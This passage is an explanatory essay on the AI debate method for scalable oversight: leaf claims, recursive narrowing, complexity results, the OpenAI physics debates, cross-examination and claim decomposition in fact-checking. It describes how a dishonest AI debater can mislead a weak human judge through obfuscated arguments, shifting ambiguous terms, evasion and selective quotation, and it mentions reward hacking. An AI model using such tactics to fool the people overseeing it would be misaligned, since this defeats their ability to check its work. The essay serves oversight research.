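# Can people reliably judge the leaf claims that AI debate comes down to?

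## What is a leaf claim, and why would a judge need to check only one?

AI debate is a method for training and checking AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, normally a person, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in the OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), and supported it with theory and one small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

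AI debate is meant for work that people cannot check. Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, rewarding the outputs that people approve of. This works for tasks people can do themselves, and for tasks they cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. It stops working once the output is too long or too hard for anyone to assess. A person who signs off a long contract drafted by an AI system is vouching for every clause, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point to cases in which misplaced commas cost companies and governments millions. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

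In a debate, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Only one side can win, so training pushes each system to find the weak points in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that claim as something to test by experiment in each setting.

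"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full answer would have had to compare beaches, temperatures and every other destination. The debate followed only one line of argument, which ended at a claim about passport processing that a person can look up.

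Everything that bears on the answer forms an argument tree, with the main claim at the top, the subclaims that support it below, and so on down. Under a rule called recursion, the debaters choose one disputed subclaim and make it the whole topic of the next round. The leaf claim is the one where this narrowing stops, and the judge decides it directly. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that in free-form debates, the dishonest side could often dodge precise questions and steer the conversation away from the weak parts of its argument, which led them to use formats with explicit recursion.

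The tree may be far too large to show anyone. The hope is that one path, picked by two strong opponents who each want to win, is good evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot rate a professional's moves but can count the final score to see who won.

### A false total in a ledger

For example, suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to £518,400. One debater says the total is £519,400. The opponent disputes this, and the judge doesn't have time to add up all the entries.

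The rules now require the debater to give one total for entries 1 to 512 and another for entries 513 to 1,024, and the two must add up to the announced figure. The judge can check that addition. The true half-totals add up to £518,400, but the debater's add up to £1,000 more, so at least one of them is false. The debater can overstate the second half by the full £1,000, overstate each half by £500, or understate the first by £300 and overstate the second by £1,300, but the two errors must sum to £1,000.

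The opponent picks a half with a false total, and the debater has to split that one in the same way. Suppose the debater keeps the whole error in one place each time. The dispute then shrinks like this:

| Round | Entries in dispute | Debater's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | £519,400 | £518,400 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | £268,100 | £267,100 |
| 2 | 513–768 | £132,900 | £131,900 |
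| 3 | 641–768 | £67,050 | £66,050 |
| 4 | 641–704 | £33,700 | £32,700 |
| 5 | 673–704 | £17,480 | £16,480 |
| 6 | 689–704 | £9,310 | £8,310 |
| 7 | 697–704 | £5,020 | £4,020 |
| 8 | 697–700 | £2,930 | £1,930 |
| 9 | 699–700 | £1,870 | £870 |
| 10 | 700 | £1,240 | £240 |

After ten rounds, the debater must defend the leaf claim that entry 700 is £1,240. The judge opens the ledger, finds £240, and the opponent wins. The judge has done ten small additions and one look-up, but the outcome depends on reading that one entry correctly.

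If the debater announces the true total, £518,400, and gives true half-totals at every step, the opponent still has to pick a half each time, but neither half contains an error. All 1,024 routes down the tree end at an entry that matches what the debater said, so the debater wins. But every half-total has to be true. If the debater defended the true total with one half £50 too high and the other £50 too low, the halves would still add up to the total, but the opponent could follow either error to an entry the debater had misstated and win.

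The opponent does most of the work in this example, because it has to know which half is false and so must be able to add up 512 entries itself. The judge can learn so much from checking one entry only because a well-informed opponent chose which one. If the opponent tossed a coin each round, and the debater kept the error in a single entry, they would reach that entry once in 1,024 debates, no more often than if the judge checked an entry at random.

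The judge's share also grows very slowly as the ledger gets longer. Doubling the ledger adds one round, and a ledger of about a million entries needs twenty. Each choice between the left and right half is one bit of information, and together the choices identify one entry. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) generalized this by measuring how many bits of a debate and its input the judge must read to decide correctly. They proved that for every question debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and they put it at around twenty for an input of a million bits.

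Their construction differs a little from the halving game. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points at one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger, the debater would write a running total beside every entry, the opponent would name a line, and the judge would check that the total on that line equals the previous total plus the entry. Nearly all of the judge's reading is to find out where to look. The count is in bits of a formal computation and leaves out the length of what the debaters write, so it is a poor guide to how many minutes a person would need.

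### From sums to PSPACE

Sums are an easy case, but the main theoretical result of the 2018 paper is that the same method works for a very large class of questions. To state this result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program. Its running time may grow polynomially with the length of its input (as the square or the cube, say), but may not double with each added symbol. They then compared how much such a judge can settle with different amounts of help.

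The judge alone can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater supplies an answer to check, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, like a sudoku. A rebuttal from a second debater lets the judge answer still more questions, and so does each further turn. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE.

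PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. The running time may be exponential, so many of these questions take far too many steps for anyone to check one by one. Examples include whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go, and what state a simulated physical system reaches after an exponential number of steps.

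Counting the primes up to 2 to the power of 100, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, is a third example, and it works like the ledger. The list has a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other number, so a debater who misstates the number of primes has misstated the list's total. Halving the list a hundred times leads to one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The halving works for PSPACE in general because a computer with limited memory has a limited number of states. With *m* bits of memory, it has at most 2 to the power of *m* states, so unless it gets stuck in a loop, its run ends within that many steps. Suppose a debater claims that the computer gets from one state to another in a certain number of steps. The debater must then give the state at the halfway point, which splits the claim into two, one for each half of the run. If the original claim was false, at least one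 of the two is false, and the opponent picks a false one to dispute next. After about *m* rounds, the dispute concerns two neighbouring states, and the judge only has to check whether one step of the program leads from the first to the second.

The theorem depends heavily on both debaters having unlimited computing power and playing perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that the opponent must work out which subclaim is flawed, and that this can be much harder than producing the subclaims.

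*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. A debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so both know that one of those assertions is false. The opponent would have to factor the number to say which one, and no known fast method does that. *Debate update* (2020) describes an early hope that debaters could show that an enormous tree could be trusted by visiting only small parts of it. Obfuscated arguments overturned that hope. Newer protocols, including Li's, require less of the opponent, but they accept only arguments that do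 not hinge on small errors in their subclaims. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, objects to the more basic assumption that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

The theorem also assumes that the judge is always right about a leaf claim. A program stands in for the person and returns "true" or "false" on the final statement, and the theorem defines the right answer to the whole question in terms of what that program returns. The 2018 result therefore gives no guarantee for a judge who sometimes gets the last check wrong.

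### The human judgment oracle

Nobody knows how to program many of the checks that matter. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues brought the person back into the theory as a human judgment oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Both debaters may consult it, which in practice means predicting what a person would say. When the judge consults it, a real person answers. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, the number of questions put to a real person stays fixed however long the disputed work is.

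The black box is also why the scheme needs two debaters. Complexity theory has methods that let a single untrusted machine convince a weak checker, but they require the exact code of the computation, so they fail when part of it is a black box. Li and colleagues remark that using them here would mean reading the code that implements human judgment. Having two debaters compete avoids this requirement.

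Li and colleagues also define a leaf claim exactly, as a claim whose answer equals the oracle's answer to a single question. Every claim above the leaves in the tree follows from the answers to its subclaims by a simple rule that all parties accept in advance, such as "true if all of these are true" or "true if most of these are". When the debate reaches a leaf, the debater wins if its answer matches the oracle's and loses otherwise.

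That leaves open what the oracle's answer is supposed to be, and the literature treats it in two ways. It can be a standard, so whatever the person says is right because the person says it. The 2023 paper starts with this use, in contracts for which "correctness is defined by human judgement", and the 2025 paper at one point uses the phrase "ground-truth oracle". One of the 2023 examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, which has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The debater states how likely a person is to say that a given study has such a flaw, perhaps three in four. If the opponent objects, the question goes to human raters, and the debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, whether or not the raters are right about the study.

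Alternatively, the oracle can be a measurement, in which a person reports a fact and may get it wrong. Entry 700 is £240 even if the judge misreads it. The 2023 paper moves to this view in its conclusion, which says that human judgement is fallible in many ways and leaves open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes from the start that the oracle can be wrong, either at random or in the same way every time. A research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise assumes that an AI system's output has a quality one could in principle know, and that human raters may systematically misjudge it.

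The theorems hold on either view, but they guarantee different things. A successful debate reproduces the verdict we would get if a person answered every leaf question in the tree and someone combined the answers by the agreed rules. That verdict is correct by definition if the oracle is a standard, but if the oracle is a measurement, the verdict can be wrong when the person misjudges a leaf claim. An error rate for leaf claims only makes sense on the measurement view, so asking whether people judge them reliably assumes that view.

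Nobody working on debate has claimed that theory can settle whether people judge leaf claims reliably. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system is safe because it was trained with debate. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that people's answers must reward correct claims reliably enough across the questions they are actually asked. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited in practice only by the capacity of the AI systems, and that the open question is whether humans are above that level. OpenAI's announcement of that paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), concedes that people might be poor judges of even the simplest facts to which debaters can reduce a dispute.

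## What do leaf claims look like in practice?

Researchers invented most of the leaf claims in the literature to explain how a protocol works. Only a few come from actual debates: games about images in 2018, physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, and a small study with language models in 2026. They range from the colour of a single dot to whether a scientific paper is correct.

### Pixels

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues showed each image to two debaters and hid it from the judge. One debater named the true digit and the other named a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six and then chose between the two digits. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick misleading pixels.

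The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and the debaters were a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so no person took part. With random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

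The judge chose between two digits rather than among ten, which sounds much easier. To allow for this, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. The honest debater did so well largely because the liar had to name its digit first, which let the honest debater pick pixels that counted against that digit. When the liar could win by getting the judge to settle on any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

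Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. The honest debater could have refuted this by showing an empty pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules only let debaters reveal pixels that were part of the digit.

The MNIST judge weighs four or six pixels together, never just one, so its task is closer to reading a very short transcript. The one-pixel leaf comes from a second game in the same paper, played by people with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters talk freely to a judge who can't see the photograph, and each may reveal one pixel per game.

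Suppose the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it's an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the honest debater then reveals. Often the pixel doesn't need to be revealed, because a debater who could expose a false colour and doesn't has effectively conceded. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal experiments for later.

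### A library version, a contract sentence and a published paper

In the July 2026 revision of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one AI system writing a large pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function through that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library, saying that the library doesn't behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. A person can now check which version is installed without reading the pull request.

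The look-up is easy, but it settles the dispute only if the versions match, because then the documentation applies and the author's trace stands. If they differ, the library function may still treat that input the same way in both, so the code may be fine. An author who knew this would say so, and the debate would need another round, ending at a claim about how the installed version behaves.

In the contract example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, a leaf is one sentence or a few. They want a human rater to see only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract that an AI system drafts, and to judge whether those sentences are right. The rater can read them in seconds, but even one misplaced comma in a contract can be expensive.

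Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Each subclaim is then that a particular paper "is both correct and supports the original claim". The subclaim fits on one line, but to check it, someone has to read the paper, look for mistakes in the data and the analysis, and decide whether the findings apply to this project. The debaters can split the claim further before the judge rules on it, but it isn't obvious that "this paper is correct" ever breaks down into things a person can look up.

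### The physics debates

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI tried to break down simpler claims than that. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. People who understood the physics well stood in for strong AI systems as the debaters. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted lay judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

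Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. *Debate update* describes a screening test that the team introduced because judges hired online were often careless. Candidates had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the subject.

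The team then moved to a format with explicit recursion. Both debaters gave an answer with supporting subclaims, and each could object to what the other had written. One claim and the objection to it became the topic of the next round. The debate stopped when no disputed objections remained or it reached a depth limit. The leaf was therefore a claim paired with an objection, and the judge decided which side won.

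The team's own illustration is about prime numbers. One debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. The judge can run through the numbers, find only 7, and decide for the objector. (The debaters first had to pin down what "between" meant, because the dishonest one gained from leaving it vague.)

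These judges had help that a judge of a bare claim would lack. They could look back at earlier rounds for context, although they were supposed to judge only the last one. They were also told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could rely on anything both debaters agreed on.

The path from a physics question to a leaf could be long. *Debate update* includes partial trees for honest arguments. Each has around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, so a complete tree would have more than 60. The honest argument for a puzzle called "Three bergs" has more than 20 nodes, but only one branch has reached a leaf.

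These are correct answers to puzzles a few sentences long. An expert can often justify such an answer briefly by using concepts that a layperson doesn't have. With a lay judge, the debater must either justify those concepts too or argue without them, and both make the tree larger.

The "Three bergs" tree also contains a claim that the honest debater would probably lose if a judge had to rule on it. The tree's writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The remedy was to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg (gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air). An honest debater therefore has to plan where the argument will end, because a true claim makes a bad leaf if the judge has no good way of checking it.

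### What the judge has to do

Leaf claims differ greatly in the work they demand:

| The judge's task | Examples | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look something up | A ledger entry; the installed version of a library | Access to a record that nobody has altered |
| See something | The colour of one pixel | A genuine image |
| Calculate | The number of primes between 5 and 10; one step of a simulation; the final score in Go | A rule with one right answer, and sometimes a computer |
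| Decide whether one thing supports another | Whether a paper supports a statistical assumption | Enough knowledge of the subject to follow the inference |
| Compare two probabilities | Whether a claim is almost certain or 96% likely | A reliable sense of small differences in likelihood |

The first three are easy, as long as the judge can get at the evidence. Irving and colleagues require that whatever the debaters reveal be impossible to fake. They point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. If a calculation is too long to do by hand, such as checking whether a thirty-digit number is prime, a computer can do it.

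Claims about support and probability are short but can still be hard to judge. The same is true of the contract sentence, since the rater has to work out what the wording would do in practice, and of much of the physics. In the partial trees with around 30 nodes, the widest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. *Debate update* calls this "probably unreasonable".

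Further splitting can't get rid of judgments of support, because every split creates a new one. In the ledger, the judge has to check that two half-totals add up to the total. In the argument about melting ice, the judge has to see that the subclaims, if true, settle what happens to the water. The physics team found that a dishonest debater could exploit this with subclaims that were all correct but misleading together, so it added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could then make the inference itself the next topic, so a debate could also end on a judgment about that inference.

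Li and colleagues handle the same difficulty by assuming people can easily verify that the answer to a claim follows from the answers to its subclaims. Their protocol may refuse a correct split that is hard to verify. This protects the judge but excludes some good arguments, and nobody knows how many. Even the rule about published papers is debatable. Counting the papers on each side is simple, but someone still has to decide whether a majority is a good reason to accept the assumption.

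### Judging a transcript instead

Most experiments since 2023 have not used leaf claims. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the judge knew were genuine. The judge read every turn, asked questions and decided when to stop, typically after about 1,000 words.

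In this set-up, the judge had to decide what a quotation showed but never had to check whether it was real, which is the easy kind of leaf claim. The main results also left out questions that needed no more than a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might have settled them. Recursion is meant to produce debates that one quotation can settle, so the study tested judges on the cases where narrowing would help least.

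In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human and AI judges read three rounds of argument totalling up to 900 words. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this differs from the debate proposed in 2018. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people about little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants who judged a debate read all of it, with three turns a side and about 100 words a turn.

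Studies with AI judges follow the same pattern. In the reading tasks of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the debaters were told that the judge would see only their arguments, not the article. The judge also reads the full transcript in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and in the full debates of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the judge takes part only once the transcript is complete. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. Their judge read the problem, the whole written solution, a critique of up to 150 words and, in one version, a rebuttal.

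In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) followed arguments down to a leaf claim. One small language model split a claim about a story into subclaims, a second model gave each subclaim a probability, and the first chose which one to pursue. They assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could check the final claim, but they had larger AI models check it several times and took a majority vote.

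The training mostly failed, partly because of the leaves. In the sample debate that Guan and Hou print, the first subclaim does not represent the main claim, and the leaf is not directly related to that subclaim. A judge could have been right about the leaf without learning anything about the original question. Guan and Hou also found that the rewards based on these verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Their models were tiny by current standards, with one to eight billion parameters, and stronger models would probably split claims more sensibly. But a judge who saw only the leaf still could not tell whether it was relevant to the original question.

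None of these experiments measured how often people judge an isolated leaf claim correctly. The cat-and-dog game was informal, and the physics team published rules, examples and failures but no success rate for the final round. The accuracy figures from transcript studies don't measure this either, because a judge can get a transcript wrong for reasons unrelated to judging a leaf claim. For example, Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistakes in their human debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence.

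Results from judging whole transcripts don't show whether the leaf error rate would be higher or lower. A leaf judge has less to read and is harder to overwhelm. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. But someone who reads a whole transcript can notice contradictions and set aside one doubtful point, whereas a leaf judge sees a single claim, which a debater with an interest in the outcome may have chosen. To measure the leaf error rate, an experimenter would have to run debates down to their leaves, show the leaves to people who had not seen the rest of the debate, and compare their verdicts with the known answers.

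## Can a leaf claim be understood without the argument around it?

Showing leaf claims to people who had not seen the debate would test their judgment only if the claims made sense on their own. Often they don't, because readers need the surrounding argument to know what "it" refers to, which year is at issue, or how the debaters have agreed to use a word. A claim is self-contained if a judge can tell what it means and whether it is true without that context.

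Missing context is mostly a nuisance in ordinary writing, but a dishonest debater can use it to win. The *Writeup* by Barnes and Christiano describes the general strategy. To establish a conclusion Y, the debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two reasonable readings. One is true but doesn't imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater defends the true reading. If the opponent disputes the step from X to Y, the debater switches to the reading that implies Y.

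No single reading of X makes the whole argument work, but only one part of the argument goes to the next round of a recursive debate. A judge who sees X alone may read it in the sense that makes it true and accept it, so the debater wins the debate about Y.

### Primes between 5 and 10

In the debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater has to argue that there are five primes up to 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To get to five, the debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.

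There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so the first subclaim is true. Whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 depends on whether that range includes 5. If it does, the second subclaim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice and can't add the two figures. If it doesn't, the ranges don't overlap, but the second subclaim is false because 7 is the only prime in the upper range.

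A judge who sees only "there are two primes between 5 and 10" might easily think of 5 and 7 and agree. The judge would need to see the other subclaim to notice that 5 is counted twice.

The honest debater solves this by asking what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the subclaim plainly false. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

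### The displacement of an iceberg

In one of the physics puzzles, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

A floating object displaces its own weight in water. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams, so that it displaces 900 millilitres, and the bubble at first accounts for 200 of them:

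| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 ml | 900 ml |
| Trapped air | 200 ml | 0 ml |
| Total | 900 ml | 900 ml |

The ice sinks lower and more of it is under water, but the total volume of ice and air under water stays the same. The water level therefore doesn't change, and nothing spills. "The displacement of the iceberg increases" is true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and only an increase in the total would cause a spill. The dishonest debater could talk about the ice when the honest one disputed the increase, and about the whole iceberg when the honest one disputed the spill.

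The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" has still more readings. It can mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, which is larger because it includes the space the air takes up. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the actual downward force, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg. Someone might also count the air that the iceberg displaces. Any of these choices can decide whether a statement about displacement is correct.

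The honest debater could try to explain to the judge that the opponent relied on the total displacement in an earlier round and is now defending only the displacement of the ice. The team found that this didn't work reliably. Ruling against anyone who said something ambiguous wouldn't work either, because honest debaters inevitably do so too.

### Too little room to be precise

The team's rules left little room for definitions. A claim and its two to four supporting subclaims had to fit into 250 characters in total, and each debater's objections into another 250. Replacing "its displacement" with "the volume of ice and trapped air below the waterline" increases the length from 16 characters to 53, more than a fifth of the limit, and the debater may have several other terms to define.

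Debaters could save space by giving a piece of text a number and using the number from then on. The judge could trust that the number stood for exactly those words, but the words could still be ambiguous.

A higher limit would have solved the iceberg problem, but some things are too large to describe in any text the judge has time to read. The *Writeup* gives the example of a computer whose memory is larger than the whole transcript of the debate. In the halving argument for PSPACE, the debater gives the exact state of the computer at the midpoint of its run. With a memory this large, the debater can only summarise the state, and a huge number of different states fit the summary.

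In the first round this does little harm. One midpoint state follows from the known start of the run, and another leads to the debater's false ending. The two differ in at least one bit, so the opponent can ask for that bit and attack the half of the run that doesn't fit the answer.

A round or two later, the debater has only summarised the beginning, the middle and the end of the stretch in dispute. Exponentially many versions of the middle fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many fit some version of the end, even if no version fits both. So the opponent can't find the half that contains the error with a manageable number of questions. Something similar may happen with concepts that experts have learned from hundreds of cases and can't reduce to a short definition.

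### Cross-examination

The team's main remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved earlier copy of the opponent to establish what a statement meant when it was made. The copy has no record of which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't pick the reading that suits the current dispute. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The exchange takes place outside the debate, and the judge reads it only if the questioner quotes it.

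In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference, because more ice under water doesn't mean more total displacement. If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If a debater contradicts itself by giving different answers at different times, the honest debater can show the judge both answers.

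In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read or a debater to write into the transcript. NEXP contains PSPACE, and researchers generally believe it is larger.

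The gain comes from being able to ask about any single symbol of such a proof. An early copy of the debater answers without knowing where the dispute has gone, so it can't adapt its answers to the dispute. Together, the answers work like a long document that the debater wrote at the start and can no longer edit. The honest debater looks for a mistake in this document and leads the debate to it, and the judge needs to see only the few symbols involved. If the opponent misreports one of those symbols, the honest debater asks the early copy about it several times and will very probably get an answer that contradicts the opponent.

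Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a related result for debaters who can do only slightly more work than the computation in dispute requires. Without cross-examination, the judge has to read descriptions of the computation's state, so the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. Cross-examination makes the work depend instead on the length of a single question to the human judgment oracle. In both cases, the work grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. They also point out that cross-examination is easy with language models, because a developer can run several copies of the same model or delete the earlier messages from the model's context before asking the question.

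Cross-examination still leaves several problems:

- **Debaters who can't find the flaw.** The NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. According to *Debate update*, realistic debaters bring the class down to MA, the questions for which every "yes" has a proof short enough for a fast checker that may make random choices. An honest debater who doesn't know where an argument fails doesn't know what to ask about.
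- **Evasion.** The copy may reply that the question makes no sense. The team hoped that the honest debater could rephrase it and, if that failed, quote the refusals as evidence of bad faith. They thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.
- **Selective quotation.** A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This helps to expose a liar, but a dishonest debater could presumably use it to fish for one careless answer from an honest opponent.
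- **Unstable training.** The rules reward a dishonest debater for answers that its own copies will match but its opponent can't predict, even though the opponent is a copy too. The team thought that this game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle down.

Experiments can't save a copy of a human debater, so they need a substitute. One option is to go back to the earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent, have the debater commit to a meaning, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

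Another option is to give each debater a teammate, who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then says what it meant. In the original version, the challenger's teammate had to guess which of two answers came from the person who had seen only part of the debate, and a correct guess won the debate. A reader pointed out in a comment on the *Writeup* that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge, whether or not anyone has changed their account of what the statement meant.

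### Other ways to supply the missing context

The team also changed what the judge had to decide. Whether a claim is true can be unclear even if every word is familiar, as with "the King of France is bald" when France has no king, so they asked the judge which of two answers was better. The question they added to every round, about the round as a whole, also asked the judge to compare two answers. In the iceberg debate, that question would let the honest debater argue directly that an increase in the volume of ice under water doesn't make the tub overflow. But the judge has to read the whole round to answer it, and the dishonest debater can still change what "displacement" means unless cross-examination has settled its meaning.

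The puzzles were sometimes so ambiguous that the debaters weren't sure which answer was right. The team therefore added a question-definer, a neutral person who ruled on what the puzzle meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other puzzles from the same set to learn their usual simplifications. They saw the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate or the answer, so they had little chance to favour either side. A question-definer can rule on whether to ignore air resistance, for example, but not on terms that the debaters introduce later, such as "the displacement due to the iceberg".

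The simplest remedy is to let the judge read the earlier rounds, as the physics team did. This partly gives up the idea that checking one step is enough. Under the character limits, the two debaters could together write up to 1,000 characters per round, so ten rounds would come to 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 words. That is still tiny compared with a full argument tree, but reading it would take about seven of the judge's ten minutes. Reading the earlier rounds also exposes the judge to everything the dishonest debater said in them. The research organisation Ought tested the opposite arrangement, in which each person sees only one step.

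### What happens when fact-checkers split a text

Fact-checking researchers have the same problem. They often check a long AI-written answer by splitting it into small claims and checking each one separately. FActScore, a method Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made this approach popular. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a reference source supports.

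Splitting an argument into separate claims can remove context needed to judge them. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives the example "it happened on Jan 6, 2021", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" was. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses a sentence saying that as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. The shortened claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the date and the exclusion, so a checker who counts the overseas departments would call it false.

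The usual fix is decontextualization, or rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone. Among later methods, SAFE replaces pronouns and vague references, VeriScore keeps times and places, and Molecular Facts makes clear which person or thing a claim is about while adding as little text as possible.

These repairs partly undo the splitting. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, point out that a claim with its context restored contains several facts again, so the checker may not know which to check. Researchers also disagree on how small a claim should be. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible and to contain enough information to rule out ambiguity. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. Debate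 at least has a practical stopping rule, since the debaters can stop once the judge can decide.

### How often missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They took 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and used four methods to extract 73,229 different claims. For claims that lacked some context, a language model wrote a second version with as much context as possible. They then searched the web separately for evidence on each version and had the model judge whether the evidence supported that version.

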